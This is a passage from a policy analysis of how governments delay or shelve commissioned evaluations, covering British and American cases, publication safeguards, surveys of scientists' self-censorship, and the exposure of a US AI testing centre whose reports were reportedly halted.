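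Joint commissioning protects a study if no single sponsor controls the text. The United States could withhold its name from the International AI Safety Report but could not stop other governments from backing it. Sedley describes similar British arrangements. An independent committee ran research on mobile phones and health for eleven years with money from the government and the phone industry. A defence ministry board that included veterans' groups and campaigners oversaw tests for depleted uranium in soldiers. The board's research came out without delay, alongside a minority's objections to the test.

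Those two examples are weaker evidence than they look, because the results suited the sponsors. The phone research found no link with cancer, and the board found no detectable exposure to uranium. A review of biofuels was a better test. The chief scientists of two departments commissioned it in 2008, when Britain had committed to a rapid increase in biofuels, and the reviewers recommended slowing down. The final report came out within six months of being commissioned. Having partners doesn't guarantee publication, though. The Arlington exercise had a nonprofit organiser and four companies, and none of them published the joint report when NIST didn't.

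Copies held outside government are easy to make and very hard to undo. They kept the climate assessments available after the website went offline, and the public draft of the alcohol study made it much easier for the scientists to publish the rest. But outside copies lack official standing, and they help only once a text has left the government. EPA finished its draft on formaldehyde in 2017 but withheld it, so outsiders had nothing to copy.

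A publication code without a penalty ranks last among these protections. Critics of the Troubled Families delay could cite one, but a leak and a parliamentary hearing did more to get the reports published. Britain has since added some pressure. Under the Evaluation Task Force's *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry*, a department that keeps failing to register its plans and reports can expect to be referred to the statistics regulator and the Treasury's spending teams. The regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, said in *Welcoming the new Evaluation Registry* (2025) that it will raise late publication with departments. The Treasury could presumably count such failures against a department when setting budgets, but the guidance doesn't mention any penalty.

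The Labor Department adopted a more promising rule that none of the ten cases had. GAO reports that since January 2008 the department's research contracts have let the contractor release a report if the responsible official has not approved it within nine months, so officials can no longer count on delay to keep a report unpublished. The clause still depends on the contractor being willing to annoy a client, and the agency can leave it out of the next contract.

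The agency's average time to release a report fell from 804 days in 2008 to 76 in 2009, according to GAO's *Employment And Training Administration* (2011), but the new clause probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The average covers only the reports released in a given year, so clearing a backlog raises that year's average and makes the next year's look much better. At least nine of the long-delayed reports went online within six weeks in the summer of 2008. Most contracts with the new clause would have been too recent to affect reports that had been waiting since 2003.

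### Successors and commissioning governments

A new administration set the work aside in most of the American cases. But the Troubled Families delay began under the government that had commissioned the evaluation. The White House told the US centre to stop publishing in the second year of the same administration that had renamed it and changed its mission. If the anonymous accounts of the Arlington report are right, the government that commissioned that report also shelved it, because it feared its successor.

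The Labor Department's backlog fits this pattern. Its researchers submitted three of the late reports on the same day in September 2003, and the department released them in August 2008. George W. Bush was president the whole time. In Sedley's nine British case studies, too, the party leading the government when the trouble started was still leading it when the research came out. This is partly because power changed hands between the main parties only once in the period he covered, roughly 2006 to 2015.

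Governments can shelve evaluations without a change of administration. They mostly do so when the findings threaten something they want to do or have already promised. An election often creates many such conflicts at once, because the new ministers have different plans and did not order the studies.

Whether a government commissioned a study or inherited it seems to affect how it sets the study aside. A government that denounces its own study admits that it wasted money or chose the wrong policy, so it has a reason to delay quietly. A successor can reject the work openly and blame its predecessor, as Nixon did with the obscenity report. But Trump's officials withheld two inherited studies, the alcohol study and the 2017 formaldehyde draft, without much public explanation.

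A change of administration can also revive a study. Biden's EPA restarted and published the formaldehyde assessment that Trump's appointees had stopped, which makes it harder to treat elections as the problem. The cases are a poor sample for judging elections in general, because Trump's administrations account for six of the ten rows. They may reflect one president's approach to government research more than what successors normally do.

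### What the known cases leave out

Ten cases cannot show how often governments shelve evaluations. These came to light because somebody leaked a draft, filed a lawsuit, held an inquiry or noticed a missed deadline. Sedley had the same difficulty, because he could not get complete lists from most departments and so examined cases that the press or others had already reported. David Walker of the Academy of Social Sciences told him that the evidence had to be "more than anecdotal" before anyone could call the problem systemic.

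Cases that never came to light probably differ from the known ones. An internal study by permanent staff, with no outside authors and no promised date, can disappear without anyone outside the agency noticing. The Arlington report nearly disappeared even though at least thirty invited testers and four companies knew about the exercise. Ministers can also avoid having to shelve a study by never ordering it, which leaves no record for an inquiry to find.

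This also affects the ranking of protections. People can sue over a missed statutory deadline but not over a report that no law required, so well-protected evaluations are more likely to become widely known when something goes wrong. Unprotected ones are probably set aside more often than the table suggests. A protection that deters ministers from trying also leaves no case to study, so a rule that looks weak here because officials got round it twice may have stopped them many more times.

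The table is also biased in the other direction, because it contains only disputed evaluations, and most government research may be published without dispute. Sedley thought departments probably published most external studies without undue delay, but he had no count to support this.

### Counting what governments publish

To measure how often a government shelves evaluations, researchers would need a list of every evaluation it had ordered, made before anyone knew the results. Some years later, they would check how many had been published, how late, and whether the unwelcome ones took longer. No such study seems to exist for a whole national government, and the available figures cover narrower questions.

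The Labor Department's figure, 20 long delays among 34 releases, is the most exact, but it covers one agency in one year, and the backlog made that year unusual. It also counts only released reports, so it leaves out any study that never came out. The agency couldn't have said how many such studies there were, because it had no system for tracking reports from completion to release. GAO recommended creating one.

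Australia's evaluation centre invited 195 public bodies from across the government to take part in a survey, and 77 answered the main questionnaire. The Australian Treasury's *State of Evaluation in the Australian Government 2026* (2026) reports that only about 25 of the 77 (32 per cent) routinely released their findings, a share similar to the year before. A separate stocktake with contributions from 41 agencies listed 847 evaluations, 305 of them complete.

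The 32 per cent is a share of agencies, so it doesn't show what proportion of its evaluations Australia publishes. An agency with one small study counts as much as a department with fifty. Agencies described their own habits, and one that publishes most of its reports might still not call this routine. More than half of those invited did not answer, and bodies that care about evaluation were probably more likely to reply. The survey does show that routine release is far from universal, even among the agencies that replied. The centre promised to report only combined results, so outsiders can't tell from the survey which agencies withhold their findings.

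Britain's register could eventually supply a better figure. Its completed evaluations cannot give a fair publication rate, because departments entered many of them after they had finished and would have found it easiest to enter those they had published. The 353 evaluations that were planned or under way in March 2025 (Evaluation Task Force, 2025) are more useful, because someone could follow them for a few years and count how many led to a public report within twelve weeks of sign-off.

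The government does not seem to be planning to do this. In its strategy for 2026 to 2029, the Evaluation Task Force intends to expand the register, but it will measure success by the number of users and evaluations and by feedback. A department could raise the number of evaluations by adding dozens of plans, even if it published none of the results. An outside researcher could do the count fairly easily because the register is public, though it would miss evaluations that departments had left out as exempt.

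### Telling a reason from a pretext

Governments sometimes have good reason to withhold findings. A report may contain a serious error. A table based on a few families can identify one of them, and a detailed account of how to defeat an AI model's safeguards can help an attacker. But these problems usually affect only part of a report or last for a limited time. For example, a government can remove a patient's name from a table and still publish the trial's results.

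It helps to check when officials first raised the objection. The Labor Department blamed its delays on inadequate methods and poor writing, but GAO found that the department had agreed to the methods at the design stage and approved earlier drafts. Some faults appear only later, for example when too few people answer a survey. An official who discovers such a fault after seeing an awkward result should be able to say what has changed since the design was approved.

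Officials should also put the reason in writing, with a date by which they will publish or explain a further delay. Ministers must not be able to move that date. University of Sheffield researchers who modelled minimum alcohol prices had agreed from the start to publish their study alongside the government's response to a consultation. The study came out in July 2013, on the same day that ministers rejected a minimum price.

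The researchers said that nobody had barred them from publishing. The agreement had a sensible purpose, to give officials up-to-date figures, but it still kept the findings out of the debate, where critics could have used them a week earlier. The study estimated that a minimum price of 45p a unit would prevent about 625 deaths a year after ten years, while the ban on below-cost sales that ministers chose would prevent about 15.

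Outside review is the best check on a claim of error, and EPA delayed that review when it held back the 2017 formaldehyde draft. The Home Office did get outside reviews of a marriage visa study that it declined to publish in 2007. Sedley reports that the home secretary cited unclear terms, unsupported statements and sampling bias in the first draft. The researchers revised the text in response, so the department needed a new reason to withhold the study, which it still didn't publish. Sedley thought the department should have released the study along with the department's criticisms, which is normally the right answer when a government and its researchers disagree about quality.

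A redacted version is a good sign, because it suggests that officials have separated the sensitive material from the merely embarrassing. Under British guidance, restrictions should cover only the sensitive part of a project. But the Evaluation Task Force lets departments decide what to classify or embargo. Its list of possible exemptions includes information about forming government policy and information "intended for future publication", and a department could fit almost any late and awkward evaluation under one of those.

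The reasons given for redaction can also be pretexts. The environment department defended the cuts to its fracking study by saying that early disclosure would close down discussion among officials, who needed room to think. The Information Commissioner later overruled the cuts. Someone outside the department therefore has to be able to read what officials removed. For classified work, that could be an inspector general or a legislative committee with security clearance.

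The White House's instruction to the US centre for testing AI does badly on most of these criteria. Officials had a plausible security concern, but they gave no public reason for the halt and no end date, and no outside reviewer is known to have checked the concern. They also stopped whole reports instead of removing the sensitive parts.

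## What happens to evaluation bodies afterwards

An official who sets aside one evaluation may also affect the next one. Staff may leave, or stay and soften what they write. Their managers may pick uncontroversial questions, and outsiders may stop trusting the body or giving it access. These effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have compared evaluators who had a study shelved with similar ones who didn't. The best data concern changes of government, which affect staff in many other ways.

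### Departures

*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) used the personnel records of about 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, leaving out political appointees and the defence department. It estimated how a new president changed an employee's chance of leaving in a given year, allowing for age, occupation, agency and the local job market. Among the government's roughly 7,000 top career managers, the departure rate rose from 7.7 per cent in other years to 9.3 per cent in a new president's first year, or about 110 extra departures.

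The effect was larger in agencies whose mission clashed with the president's politics, such as a liberal agency under a Republican. If the president also paid little attention to the agency's work, an estimated 25.9 per cent of its top managers left over three years that included a transition. The estimate was 19.8 per cent over three years without a transition, in agencies that did not clash with the president's politics and were a high priority for the president.

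Lower-ranking staff hardly reacted. Employees in the upper professional grades, just below the top managers, were slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year, perhaps because departures above them opened up promotions. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found no political cycles in the civil service. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since Bolton's team found a sizeable effect only among top managers.

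A change of president probably doesn't drive out many evaluators, but an evaluation body may still lose the senior manager who knows how to get an awkward report through clearance.

Neither study covers the second Trump administration, which set out to shrink the workforce. Eos reports that federal employment fell by 9.9 per cent between September 2024 and January 2026, to about 2.08 million, and the education institute lost nearly nine-tenths of its staff. The administration pushed out many of those who left, so the figures don't show how many would have quit over suppressed work. The evidence that people quit for this reason is mostly individual stories, such as Rick Piltz's resignation from the climate programme in 2005.

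### What scientists keep to themselves

In February and March 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, surveyed scientists at sixteen federal agencies. Its staff wrote the questions with a survey centre at Iowa State University, which collected the answers. The group's *Science Under Trump* reports that 20 per cent of respondents said they had censored themselves on climate change. In answer to another question, 18 per cent said they had been asked to leave the phrase "climate change" out of their work. The figure was 35 per cent at EPA and 47 per cent at the National Park Service.

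Few people answered the survey. *A Survey of Federal Scientists* (Larson and Connor, 2018), the Iowa State centre's account of its methods, reports 4,211 usable responses from 63,126 eligible people, or 6.67 per cent. The rate at EPA was 3.02 per cent. In *We Surveyed Thousands of Federal Scientists*, Carter (2018) acknowledged on the group's behalf that the overall rate was lower than usual.

This could bias the results in either direction. Scientists who were angry with the administration had more reason to reply, while frightened ones had more reason not to. Some scientists told the survey centre that their agency's rules forbade them to reply. Twenty per cent of the respondents is at most about 840 people, or 1.3 per cent of those eligible. The survey is good evidence that some scientists censored themselves, but it is a weak guide to how many did.

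The group surveyed six agencies again under President Biden. *Getting Science Back on Track* (Desikan and Carter, 2023) reports better morale and working conditions, though *Federal Scientists Are Feeling More Empowered Under Biden* (Government Executive, 2023) notes that some fears remained.

Canada has better figures, including some from before and after. In June 2013 the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), the largest union of government scientists, hired the polling firm Environics to survey its members. Of the 15,398 people invited, 4,069 (26 per cent) took part. PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013) reports that 90 per cent did not feel free to speak to the media about their work, and that 24 per cent had been asked to leave out or change information for non-scientific reasons. The 24 per cent includes requests from businesses and campaigners, and a footnote gives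 19 per cent for managers and political staff alone.

The union opposed the government's restrictions, and members with a grievance may have been more eager to answer its survey. The stated margin of error, 1.6 percentage points, accounts only for chance, not for this possible bias.

Justin Trudeau's government took office in November 2015 and promptly said scientists could speak to the media. Environics repeated the survey in mid-2017, and 18.5 per cent of those invited responded. According to PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science*, the share who felt unable to speak freely had fallen to 53 per cent. But 73 per cent still feared censure or retaliation if they publicly challenged a decision that could harm the public, down from 86 per cent. One respondent complained that middle managers carried on "as if there had never been an election".

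These surveys suggest that scientists can stay cautious for well over a year after a government lifts a restriction, though the questions were more about talking to journalists than about publishing studies. Staff at an evaluation body may likewise need more than a new instruction before they write frankly again.

Formal complaints are a poor measure of political interference in scientific decisions. GAO's *Scientific Integrity* (2022) examined four US health agencies and found that none had procedures for reporting it. According to HSToday, the agencies knew of no formal internal allegations between 2010 and 2021. But when GAO held interviews and opened a confidential hotline, employees at three of the four agencies described incidents they saw as interference.

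Some employees didn't report incidents because they feared retaliation, while others didn't know how to or assumed that their leaders already knew. Government Executive (2022) reports that a few people at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration believed interference had led to altered or suppressed findings. GAO was recording what employees believed, and people who call a hotline are not a representative sample. But an agency can't treat a lack of complaints as proof that nothing happened.

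### The back-pain guideline

The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research gave up a line of work after a political attack. Congress created the agency in 1989 to find out which medical treatments work, and from 1992 it issued nineteen guidelines for doctors, each written by a panel of outside experts. Deyo, who served on the low back pain panel, writes in *Hope or Hype* that four of its twenty-three members were surgeons. The panel found little evidence for surgery as a first treatment and advised doctors and patients to try other remedies first.

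Back surgeons had a lot to lose, because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, might have stopped paying for some operations. According to Washington Monthly, they flooded Congress with letters calling the panel biased. The North American Spine Society, their professional association, attacked the panel's methods. A maker of screws for spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, asked a court to block the guideline. The agency published it anyway in 1994.

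Congress, not the Clinton administration, threatened the agency. Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon, had founded a lobbying group, the Center for Patient Advocacy. According to a history of the agency quoted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*, one of his patients worked for Henry Bonilla, one of the congressmen he won over. Bonilla and two colleagues led the effort to end the agency's funding, and in 1995 the House voted to do so.

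The Senate restored part of the money with help from a few Republicans. Washington Monthly puts the cut at 21 per cent of a $159 million budget, and Deyo puts it at 25 per cent. An agency spokeswoman recalled in Managed Care (1999) that "we were cut in half".

The agency was attacked partly because of the guideline and partly because the new Republican majority in the House wanted a smaller government. The agency was on a list of 140 programmes the majority hoped to eliminate. The list also included the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's own adviser on science and technology, which closed in September 1995 after producing nearly 800 reports, according to AcademyHealth. Two years earlier, eye surgeons had attacked the agency's research on cataracts without putting its budget at risk, but the back surgeons made their similar complaint to a Congress that was already looking for programmes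 to cut.

The agency stopped issuing guidelines in 1996. Instead, it paid research centres to review the evidence and left other organisations to turn the reviews into advice. In Government Executive's *Reinventing a Health Agency* (1997), the agency's administrator, John Eisenberg, presented this as a way to gain "an even bigger voice". Deyo attributes the change to intimidation.

There was a reasonable case for the change, because the agency had less money and doctors may accept advice more readily from their own professional bodies than from the government. But the agency could no longer give Medicare explicit guidance on what to cover, which was the part of its work that had threatened surgeons' incomes.

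The retreat helped the agency survive. Congress renewed it with overwhelming support in 1999, according to *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003), under a name that no longer contained the word "policy". A statute would not have helped it much in 1995, because Congress both passes statutes and decides the agency's funding.

Researchers outside government have recently reported choosing safer subjects too. Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* covers a survey of American scientists in which almost half said that since January 2025 they had reframed research topics for fear of the consequences. More than a third had abandoned plans to study at least one topic. The second figure is more worrying, because reframing may only mean describing the same project in different words. Government evaluators may behave differently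 from these academics, many of whom were seeking federal grants.

### How exposed AI evaluators are

Evaluators of frontier AI can leave more easily than most civil servants because the companies whose models they test want to hire people with their skills and can pay several times a government salary. Bolton's team found that federal employees are more likely to leave when local jobs are plentiful, though this did not hold for the upper professional grades.

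The US centre has lost two directors since April 2026. ABC News reports other departures but does not say how many people left or why, so the evidence does not show that anyone left because of the halt on publishing. In the summer, Transformer still counted the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But the office is so small that a few resignations could end a line of testing.

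No survey of self-censorship among AI evaluators seems to exist. The Arlington red-teaming report may be an example of self-censorship, if officials held it back because they expected the next administration to dislike it.

It is also hard to say whether the centre has turned to safer questions. Its July 2026 reports were narrower than earlier ones, but they followed the reported halt, so the change may reflect an order rather than the staff's caution. If the centre registered its planned evaluations, as British departments now must, outsiders could at least see which ones it dropped.

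The evaluators' most obvious weakness is that they depend on developers for access, whereas EPA never needed a manufacturer's permission to read studies of formaldehyde. Developers take part voluntarily in the United States and Britain, so a company that feared a leak or a politically slanted report could stop cooperating.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models. Recent ones credit UK AISI, but not the American centre, with finding flaws. This probably reflects resources more than trust, as Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the centre's. Anthropic's models were also on the market by 12 June, days after the reported halt, so most of the testing in its system card must have happened before the halt. The centre may also have found flaws that the companies didn't list.

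No developer is publicly known to have ended its testing agreement with the centre, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But continued access doesn't prove that an evaluator is trustworthy. A company may prefer an evaluator that never publishes, and the public would lose confidence in that evaluator long before the company did.

Delay also does more harm to AI evaluations, so an official who wants to bury one may only need to ask for another round of review. The cancer figure for formaldehyde barely changed between 1991 and 2024, so the assessment was still useful when it finally came out. The centre reported on one DeepSeek model in September 2025 and on a newer one the following May. If officials had held the first report for nine months, the limit in the Labor Department's research contracts, it would have appeared after the report on the newer model.

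Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Deyo himself called the back-pain guideline obsolete less than eighteen months after its release, partly because it had taken so long to publish, according to Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Low Back Guideline Is Obsolete, Says Richard Deyo, MD*. A useful deadline for publishing AI evaluations would probably be a few weeks. The centre has shown it can publish that quickly by releasing its assessment of GLM-5.2 nine days after completing it.

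In other ways AI evaluators are less exposed. They don't need permission to test an open-weight model. Several teams can also test the same model at once, so one government can't easily hide a flaw that others can look for. By contrast, when the Education Department stopped its trial of coaching for teenagers with disabilities, no other team could finish it.

### Closer to the White House

Some people think the US centre could gain influence and money from its informal reporting line to the White House. The argument is worth taking seriously because the centre has had expertise but not much influence, for example over the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June.

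The British case partly supports this view. The chief technology officer of UK AISI also advises the prime minister, and the institute still publishes research. But it was publishing before she began advising him, and ministers are not known to have told it to stop. The American centre moved closer to the White House after officials there had reportedly halted its reports.

The promised money has not yet appeared. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. ABC News still reported the same $10 million appropriation in November. It is early to judge, but any large increase would have to come from the new Democratic Congress, which may not want to pay for an office that answers informally to a Republican president's staff.

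The health agency survived by distancing itself from decisions while continuing to publish its evidence. The centre is instead growing closer to decision-makers and publishing little or nothing. Its staff may get a better hearing that way, but only for as long as those decision-makers want to listen. If a new president's advisers ignored the centre, it would have few recent reports to help persuade Congress that it was worth funding.
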